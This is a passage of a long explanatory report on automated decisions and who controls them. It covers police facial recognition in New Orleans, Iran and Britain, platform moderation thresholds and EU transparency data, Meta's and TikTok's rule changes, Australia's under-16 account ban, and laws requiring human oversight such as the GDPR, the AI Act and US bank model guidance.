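Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts to her officers in April 2025 because they might breach the ordinance. State police and federal agencies continued to receive them. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, the state police sent the men's details to Project NOLA, whose cameras found two of them in less than ten minutes. Police arrested one of the two. Kirkpatrick cited the case as evidence that the city needed the technology, preferably in a system of its own.

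A proposed ordinance would have allowed live facial recognition for missing people and 49 listed crimes, from murder to purse snatching. It would have banned using the technology for immigration enforcement, but a new state law made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from immigration agencies. Opponents argued that the ban would therefore fail once a city system existed. Lagarde argued that a private network would protect the data better, because he would refuse such requests. The ACLU of Louisiana replied that the agencies could subpoena him. The council postponed its vote, and the proposal stalled.

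In September 2025 Project NOLA ended the New Orleans police department's remote access to its cameras, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Officers then had to visit a monitoring centre or request footage. The city had released video of a homicide to a television production company, and Project NOLA objected to such releases without the camera owners' consent. It demanded a new ordinance, which meant that a private organisation was using its control of the cameras to put pressure on an elected government.

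New Orleans police regained access to Project NOLA's network after Kirkpatrick met Lagarde on 4 November 2025, but live face alerts remained off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde that month so he could use facial recognition to find suspects. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, presumes that this has continued, but the records end in November 2025 and concern searches for particular suspects rather than automatic alerts.

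The police dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. The 2022 ordinance let investigators ask third parties for evidence about a specific crime, so the police may have had some basis for this position. But if asking someone else to run the software never counts as use, the police can avoid both the ordinance's limits and its reporting duty by leaving the software in private hands.

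### What city councils can control

Some US cities require police to get the city council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The ACLU of Georgia, which wants such a law in Atlanta, counts 26 jurisdictions that have one, home to nearly 18 million people. These laws typically make police publish what a system does, how they will use it and what it costs. The council can then attach conditions or refuse. New York's 2020 law is weaker because it requires police to publish their policies but gives the council no vote on each system. Aronczyk (2026) reports in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that New York's police paid for and adopted their systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

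Councils usually exert control through funding. That worked badly on Project NOLA, because donors and camera hosts paid for the network, but it works better on equipment that the city buys or that comes with a grant. In August 2026 the New Orleans council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). A month later New Orleans refused to take part in a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*, 2026).

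### Central direction in Iran

In Iran, the national authorities decide whom the cameras look for, and a woman can become a target just for leaving her hair uncovered. The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on the country in November 2022, after Jina Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. In April 2023, Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves and send them warnings by text message.

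The mission's report of March 2025 describes a police app called Nazer. Police officers and members of the public whom the authorities have vetted can report a vehicle in which a woman is not wearing a headscarf. They enter the number plate, place, date and time. The system flags the vehicle to the police and sends its registered owner a text message warning that the police may impound the vehicle if the offence is repeated. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

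A number plate identifies a car's owner, who may be the woman's father or a taxi driver. The system can therefore punish one person for another's clothing and give owners a reason to police their passengers. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and southern Iran, and facial recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran. Iran did not let the investigators into the country, so they relied on witnesses, documents and official statements, which are better evidence of what the authorities ordered than of how accurately the software works.

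Parliament passed a harsher headscarf law in 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior political and military leaders, halted it that December because they feared the consequences. Appearing without a headscarf was still an offence under the older penal code, and the mission found that surveillance continued. A driver could ask the police to release her car, but no independent regulator could inspect the system, and no local council could withdraw its cameras.

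### Britain's rules on watchlists

British police also choose who goes on their watchlists, but a court has told them to limit that choice. South Wales Police used live facial recognition near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist either time, and he challenged the force in court.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the deployments unlawful. The judges held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category in its policy covered people the police wanted intelligence about, which could have included almost anyone. The force had also not properly assessed the privacy risks or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

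Bridges lost on one point that matters for later cases, because the court accepted that the effect on him had been proportionate to the benefit, since the software scanned his face briefly and then deleted the data. The judgment therefore left police free to scan crowds, as long as they wrote clearer rules.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022 that requires a force to say which categories of people it will look for and why it needs to look for them at a given place. A senior officer authorises each deployment, and staff make a new watchlist for it and delete the list afterwards. The categories include wanted people, those under court conditions and missing people, and in some circumstances victims, possible witnesses and close associates of someone the police are looking for.

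So a British watchlist, like Project NOLA's, can include someone whom nobody suspects of a crime. The rules do not keep the lists short either. The Manchester list had 9,233 people in December 2025, about 37 times as many as Project NOLA's. Unlike Project NOLA's, the British categories are public, and a named officer is answerable for using them. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can demand the force's records, and a court can declare its policy unlawful.

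The police still write most of these rules. They have relied on their general common-law powers, together with human rights, equality and data protection law. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition, and the consultation proposed a new body to oversee the technology. A statute could let Parliament decide which categories of people the cameras may look for, instead of leaving this to police guidance.

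The proper limits of police discretion remained in dispute. In January 2026 the High Court heard a case against the Metropolitan Police by Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom its cameras had misidentified, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to deploy the cameras and whom to look for. The Met has since announced plans to use the cameras more widely.

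## How do online services decide automatically, and who sets their rules?

On a social network, software usually makes the first decision about a new post, and often the only one. It publishes the post, restricts it or sends it to a human moderator for review. Marketplaces, app stores and map services check product listings, apps and reviews in much the same way. The company that runs the service writes most of the rules, but governments and parliaments now dictate some of them.

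### From upload to account closure

The first check is matching, in which software turns each uploaded picture or video into a hash, a digital fingerprint, and looks for it on a list of fingerprints of banned files. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes this method for known images of child sexual abuse. Google removes the file, reports it to a US clearing house for such cases and may disable the account. An exact fingerprint would change completely if someone cropped the picture slightly, so services often use fingerprints that change only a little when the picture does. One common type consists of 256 ones and zeros, and software may treat two images as the same if the number of differing digits is within a threshold of about 30.

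Matching finds only material that somebody has already listed. To find new material, the service needs a classifier, a model that estimates the chance that a post breaks a particular rule. Papaevangelou and Votta explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) that platforms find terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by matching, while hateful posts may need both a classifier and a person. Google trains its classifiers on content that its reviewers have removed, so the reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes, shape what the classifiers detect.

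The service then compares the classifier's score with two thresholds. It automatically removes posts that score above the upper one, sends those between the two to a queue for moderators, and takes no action on the rest.

Besides removing a video, a service may hide it from children or stop its maker from earning money from it. In reports that large platforms filed with the EU in November 2023, about 93% of the restrictions concerned the visibility of content and 6.5% concerned accounts (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024). Platforms suspended nine in ten of those accounts and closed the rest permanently.

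Users who repeatedly break the rules can lose their accounts. YouTube, for example, normally closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days and removes all its videos. In the first half of 2025, Google reported 52.6 million actions for YouTube in the EU, excluding advertisements. Of these, 9.7 million were videos and posts removed because their channel was closed, which did not require finding a violation in each one. Google also shut 1.46 million people and businesses out of all its services, almost always for spam. Delivery and taxi drivers who lose their app accounts also lose work, which an EU directive on platform work addresses separately.

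### What moving the two thresholds does

Suppose a network receives a million posts a day, of which 28,000 break a rule. Its classifier gives each post an accurate probability.

| Estimated chance of a violation | Posts | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 90% to 95% | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| 60% to 90% | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 30% to 60% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Under 30% | 967,000 | 3,600 |

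The network can set its thresholds in many ways. The next table compares five, on the generous assumption that moderators never make a mistake.

| Automatic removal from | Human review from | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Posts to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 200 | 7,600 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 60% | 600 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| 95% | 30% | 200 | 3,600 | 23,000 |
| 90% | No review | 600 | 13,600 | 0 |
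| 60% | No review | 2,600 | 7,600 | 0 |

Lowering the upper threshold from 95% to 90% saves 5,000 reviews a day and causes 400 more wrongful removals. A manager who makes this change accepts one wrongful removal for every 12.5 reviews saved. Lowering the other threshold from 60% to 30% adds 10,000 reviews and catches 4,000 more violations, or one for every 2.5 reviews. To find the last 3,600 violations, moderators would have to read another 967,000 posts, or 269 for each violation.

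In the fourth row, 96% of the removals are correct (the software's precision), and the software catches 51% of all violations (its recall). Facebook reported almost the same figures for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, with precision of 96% and recall of 52%, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, which is compatible with the other two figures because nearly all posts break no rule. In the example, software that removed nothing would still be right about 97.2% of posts.

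TikTok reported precision of 98% and recall of 94%. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. A gap that wide within one company suggests that its teams calculated recall differently, so comparing platforms by these numbers is risky. Recall is also hard to estimate because missed violations, like the missed events in the French camera trial, are difficult to count.

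### Deciding by ranking

A social network also decides what people see by choosing the order of posts. A ranking system predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in certain ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a video network gives a weight of 1 to watching to the end, 5 to sharing and −50 to reporting the video. The system predicts that a user has a 40% chance of finishing video A, a 2% chance of sharing it and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. For video B the chances are 30%, 6% and 0.6%. A scores 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45, and B scores 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.30, so A comes first.

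If the company changes the weight of a report from −50 to −10, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.54. B now comes first for this user and for everyone with similar predictions. If most people watch only the first few videos they are offered, the maker of A may lose much of the audience, even though the company hasn't removed anything and neither video has broken a rule.

Companies also use ranking as a penalty. Google lowers websites in its search results if they attract many valid copyright complaints. In the reports Kaushal and colleagues studied, platforms rarely ticked the box for demotion. But when they chose "other" as the type of visibility restriction, half the time the explanation was that a video was not eligible for TikTok's main recommendation feed. Such a video stays online, and its maker's followers can still find it.

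EU law requires a platform to explain a demotion it imposes as a penalty. Platforms do not have to explain each ordinary ranking decision, so the public record of moderation omits the decisions that ranking systems make most often.

### Billions of statements of reasons

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. When a platform restricts content or an account because it finds a violation of the law or of its own terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. It must also file a copy, without personal data, in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 the database contained about 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, or about 21 million a day, filed by 367 platforms. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

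A copy of the European Commission's search page with entries from April 2025 shows a six-month total of 10.7 billion statements. In mid-June 2026, the Commission's total was 2.24 billion. Social networks can't account for a drop this large. The eight largest filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues, so the total would have fallen by far less even if all eight had stopped filing.

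Most of the statements come from marketplaces, especially Google Shopping, which lists products from many online shops. In the first half of 2025, Google took 2.61 billion actions there, 2.39 billion of them for what it calls a "data defect". Shops upload their catalogues as data files, and software checks each product, mostly before anyone can see the listing. If a shop uploads 100,000 products with the same mistake, it can receive 100,000 restrictions. People, not software, detected the problem in about one case in 25,000. In the 2023 data of Kaushal and colleagues, Google Shopping's most common reason was advertising text placed over a product picture.

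Maynard warns in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that almost any total across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping. This applies to the 43% as well. If a marketplace changes how it labels its decisions, the share of automated decisions in the whole database can jump, even if no social network has changed how it treats posts.

### What the platforms' own reports reveal

Large platforms must also publish summaries of their moderation twice a year. Since July 2025 they have had to collect the figures in a common format. The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that this would make it possible to check the summaries against the database. Trujillo and colleagues made that comparison for the eight largest social networks. The table shows how many actions some of these networks took on their own initiative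 to enforce their terms in the second half of 2025. The two columns should be about equal.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

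The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as decided without automation and on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, which fits its own report fairly well.

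Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently. That would explain how X could score worst of the eight for its database entries but tie for best for its reports. It also means that the database doesn't reliably show how much moderation is automatic, because Facebook may automate as much as TikTok but fill in the form differently.

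Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions that Kaushal and colleagues examined in the database on their own terms and only 0.2% on the law. Much of what breaks the terms is also illegal, but citing the terms is easier for a company than applying the laws of 27 countries. Papaevangelou and Votta looked at 439 million statements from eight social networks and found that 99% of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. When TikTok and YouTube restricted something in a single country, a person was more likely to have been involved and the decision took longer.

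The form that platforms fill in also makes it hard to learn which term a user broke. It offers 17 broad categories, and the one that platforms used most in September 2026 was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that this catch-all's subcategories for nudity and age restrictions overlap with other categories, such as the protection of minors. Any forbidden post also breaks the platform's terms, so the catch-all is always accurate, and nothing obliges the company to choose a more precise category.

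### An owner changes the rules: Meta in January 2025

The owner of an online service can change such terms quickly. On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, head of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the US. Users would instead write notes on misleading posts. Meta also loosened its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It needed no regulator's approval in the US. Its own Oversight Board later criticised the haste of the changes.

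The announcement's changes to the automated systems got less attention but may affect more posts. Meta had been scanning for violations of all its rules. It would now scan only for illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and act on less serious ones only after a user complained. It would also require much more certainty before removing a post and end most automatic demotions. In the example above, these changes would raise the upper threshold and, for minor violations, switch off automatic removal.

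Kaplan's reason was that Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 show fewer enforcement mistakes and more views of harmful content, as he predicted. The company reported about half as many mistakes in the US as in the previous quarter. On Facebook, the share of views that went to violent and graphic content rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly one view in every 4,000. The share for bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points. Meta attributed part of these increases to users posting more such content, so the new thresholds may not explain all of them.

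In these measurements, Meta counts only what violates its current rules. An insult about immigrants that was forbidden in December and allowed in January no longer counts as a violation, so the figures don't measure whether users now see more of what the old rules prohibited. Campaign groups, including GLAAD and UltraViolet, surveyed about 7,000 users, most of whom said that harmful content had increased. But the groups opposed the changes and recruited the participants themselves, so the answers probably overstate how widespread that view is. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to apply the old rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change.

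### From contract moderators to language models

Large platforms have long hired outside firms to supply moderators, who check posts against a detailed rulebook. According to Papaevangelou and Votta, TikTok reported 5,827 moderators for the EU in 2023, or one for every 21,000 users, and LinkedIn reported 146, or one for every 310,000. The companies counted moderators differently. Software made a far larger share of TikTok's decisions than of LinkedIn's, so having many moderators doesn't mean that people make most of the decisions.

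Changing a rule under this system is slow because the company has to rewrite the rulebook, retrain the moderators, wait until they have labelled enough new examples and then retrain the classifier. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the company can skip most of these steps because the model can apply the written rule directly. OpenAI described this method in 2023 in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples, and the model labels the same examples without access to the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its choice, clarify the policy's wording and try again. OpenAI said this could cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

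Platforms have since come to rely more on automated moderation. In January 2025, Meta said it had begun using language models for a second opinion before removing some posts, and in March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside moderation firms. TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025 and said automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals.

Contract moderators have little formal power over policy, but thousands of them interpret it, each in a slightly different way. A language model applies one interpretation to every post, including any misreadings, much as the Dutch student grants software did. This gives more power to whoever writes the instructions. If the platform rents the model from another company, an update by that company could change the decisions while the platform's written policy stays the same.

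A study by Ranucci and colleagues suggests that a language model can apply vague rules badly. They asked GPT-4.1 to match passages from platforms' terms with the EU's categories. In 23 of the 60 passages to which the model assigned at least one category, a human reader found none. The test used policy documents rather than users' posts, a model that was already old, and only one human reader. The researchers could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors and how much from overlapping categories. A newer model might read more carefully, but it couldn't choose correctly between two categories that both apply.

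### A government changes who runs the recommender: TikTok in the US

The US government changed who controls TikTok and left its rules to the new managers. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American politicians feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence which videos they saw. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the US business or face a ban. The law also prohibited the separated business from cooperating with ByteDance in operating the recommendation algorithm.

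The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump postponed its enforcement several times and in September 2025 approved a plan for a joint venture. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15% of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and other investors hold the rest.

According to TikTok's announcement, the powers are divided as follows.

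| Matter | Who controls it in the US |
|---|---|
| Content rules and moderation | The joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the recommender | The joint venture, using US users' data |
| Storage of the data and the recommender | Oracle's cloud, under the joint venture's security programme |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls |

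The recommender came from ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture. Critics in Congress asked whether this arrangement satisfies the ban on cooperation. A licence need not give ByteDance any say in daily operation, but the joint venture might depend on ByteDance for major improvements. If so, part of the power to change the underlying design stays abroad, even though the joint venture can change the weights and the training data.

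Retraining can also change what people see without any political intention. A model that learns only from American viewers may make worse predictions about a video that first became popular in Korea, and so recommend it less. To an individual user, this might look similar to a change the owners made to favour a political view.

Such causes were hard to tell apart in the first days under the new management. Some users reported that their videos about immigration raids got no views, and others that they couldn't send messages containing the name of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Many suspected censorship. The joint venture blamed a power failure at a data centre, and Oracle confirmed that it had had a weather-related outage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation. An outage explains missing views well, since it would affect videos on every subject. To test for censorship,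 researchers would need to compare the views of similar videos with different political messages, preferably from both before and after the takeover. The law that forced the change of ownership gives outside researchers no right to such data.

### A parliament orders an age check: Australia

Australia's parliament went further and told platforms what their systems must achieve. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media services have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Parliament set the age limit but let the companies choose how to check ages. They can estimate age from a person's face or online behaviour, or ask for proof.

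Estimating age from a face involves another threshold. Suppose a program's estimates are right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of two years. If a platform admits everyone whose estimated age is at least 16, about 31% of 15-year-olds get in and 31% of 17-year-olds are wrongly refused. If it requires an estimate of at least 18, only about 7% of 15-year-olds get in, but 69% of 17-year-olds are refused and have to prove their age in another way. The law requires "reasonable steps" but doesn't specify which error matters more. A platform that earns money from its users has a reason to prefer the lower threshold, while a high maximum fine is a reason to prefer the higher one.

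The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that three months after the rule took effect, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. Most children who had accounts before the rule kept them or opened new ones, and eSafety cited weak age checks as the main reason, according to a Reuters report carried by FBC News.

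The fall is probably real, although children may also have become less willing to admit to an account. It seems to have had much less effect on what they watch. In the same survey, 81.5% of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). So at least 39% used one without an account of their own, for example by watching YouTube without logging in. The law allows this because it regulates accounts, not viewing. Parents also knew less about their children's habits than before. That may be a side effect, because parents can't supervise a child's account if the child doesn't have one.

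AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey taken six months after the ban began. Only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to check their age, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. In the same survey, 78% still used social media, so at least 47% of all children were using it without ever having had a scan. This suggests that better scanning software would solve only part of the problem, because the platforms hadn't scanned most children.

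By June 2026, platforms had removed more than five million accounts belonging to under-16s, according to the government. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates, unused or opened by younger children. The total doesn't show how many belonged to adults whom the software mistook for children. The government was dissatisfied and announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, as AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. The government also planned to let eSafety demand documents from the platforms and the companies that supply their age checks.

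These powers address a weakness in the original law. Parliament could set the rule, but the regulator depended largely on the platforms to learn how they applied it. In October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026). Opponents of the rule had also gone to court, with hearings due in November. In December TikTok became the first platform to be fined, for allegedly hindering eSafety's investigation into whether it enforces the age limit, according to The Queenslander's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026).

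## What do law and regulators require of human oversight?

Laws on automated decisions impose two kinds of duty. Some apply to individual cases, such as the duty to have a person review a refused loan if the applicant asks. Others apply to the whole system, such as a bank's duty to test its credit model or a supplier's duty to build in a way to stop the system. An institution can meet every duty about individual cases and still refuse thousands of people under a rule that nobody outside the institution has examined.

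| Rule | Duty about a single case | Duty about the whole system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A legal ground for deciding without a person; usually human review on request | None in Article 22; another article requires an impact assessment | 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Human review on request | None in the provisions that replaced Article 22 | February 2026 |
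| Platform-work directive (EU) | A person decides on closing a worker's account | An evaluation at least every two years | December 2026, where national law is ready |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Two people confirm a biometric match, with exceptions | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act audits (EU) | None | An independent audit every year | 2023 |
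| Model-risk guidance (US) | None | Testing and expert challenge, but not compulsory | April 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review | Mainly record-keeping | January 2027 |

### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article applies to any type of software, from a fixed knock-out rule to a machine-learning model. It is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that it works as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

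There are three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records and biometric data used to identify people.

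"Necessary" means more than convenient. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift them. An online lender could make a similar argument about volume, but a bank with 20 applications a day would struggle to.

Under the same guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely passes on the computer's result without influencing it. To count as human involvement, a review must be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

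In the German banks' green, yellow and red system, red cases fall under Article 22 because no person considers them, while yellow cases fall outside it if the risk analyst really decides. An analyst who has to decide 400 yellow cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum time, so a court would have to judge from the bank's records whether 72 seconds is enough.

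The GDPR doesn't cover police work. A parallel 2016 directive bans the police from taking solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees human intervention. Live facial recognition normally falls outside this ban because an officer looks at each alert before anyone stops a passer-by.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make most significant decisions automatically on ordinary legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. They no longer have to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the person agreed. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions close to the old ones still apply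 to decisions that use sensitive data.

A refused applicant may notice little difference, since in both systems they can usually ask for a person. The change matters more to lenders, because an EU lender needs one of the three exceptions before it removes people from the process, while a British lender can remove them first and provide the safeguards afterwards.

The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which roughly matches the earlier EU guidelines. But the law also lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government could decide, without passing a new Act, that a quick glance at a screen is enough.

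### Drivers and couriers

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The EU's 2024 platform-work directive gives them stronger protection than Article 22, whether they are employees or self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker's consent doesn't remove this duty. Workers can also ask for a review of significant decisions that software merely supported.

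The directive also covers the policy behind the decisions. At least every two years, a platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its automated systems affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal and other penalties for doing so. Few other oversight laws address the personal risk of overriding a system.

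Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania did so in time. Unions warn that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Until a country writes the directive into its law, couriers there generally can't enforce it against a private platform and have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

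### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by how risky their use is. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
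- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the institution that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules don't set a target for how many errors reviewers must catch. A supplier can comply by warning reviewers about automation bias, even if the warning doesn't change what they do.

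The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, but not detecting financial fraud. It also includes remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, but not software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. Number plate readers aren't covered by the biometric entry because they are not biometric systems. Ordinary content moderation isn't listed.

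Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can exempt the police and border authorities if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

Since February 2025, a separate article has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, whereas British police need only a senior officer's authorisation.

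### The new timetable

The duties for high-risk lending and biometric systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

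The Act also contains a grace period for systems already in use. A private bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. If yearly retraining on new loans counts as such a change, Article 14 could apply to more lenders in its first years. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

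So banks in the EU don't yet have to follow Article 14 when they score borrowers. The GDPR still applies, and it requires them to assess the impact of a risky system before using it.

### Auditing the largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online services, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay an independent firm to audit them at least once a year. The auditors check whether the service has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks that its moderation and ranking systems create every year and taking reasonable measures to reduce them.

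The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the company has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. The auditor can't order changes, but the European Commission can, and it can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

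An audit covers the whole system but can address only certain questions about it. When Meta loosened its rules on speech about immigration, an auditor could have asked whether the company had assessed the risks to users in the EU, but could not have told Meta which insults to forbid. Auditors have also left obvious inconsistencies in place. The large gaps described earlier between platforms' own reports and the public database date from the second half of 2025, after auditors had examined these companies.

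### Bank models in the US

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a bank may refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application. Bank regulators focus on the quality of the models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance from 2011 with SR 26-2, which accompanies the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

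The guidance describes how a bank should develop a model, test it before use and compare its predictions with what later happens. It relies on "effective challenge", in which experts examine the model critically. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. This human oversight applies to the system and doesn't involve reviewing individual applicants. A bank should also check any model it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code.

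The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The new guidance lets banks decide how often to review each model, whereas the 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks, such as United Wholesale Mortgage. One of the agencies also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

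Generative and agentic AI are excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are expected to govern these tools through their general risk management. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### How a knock-out rule escapes

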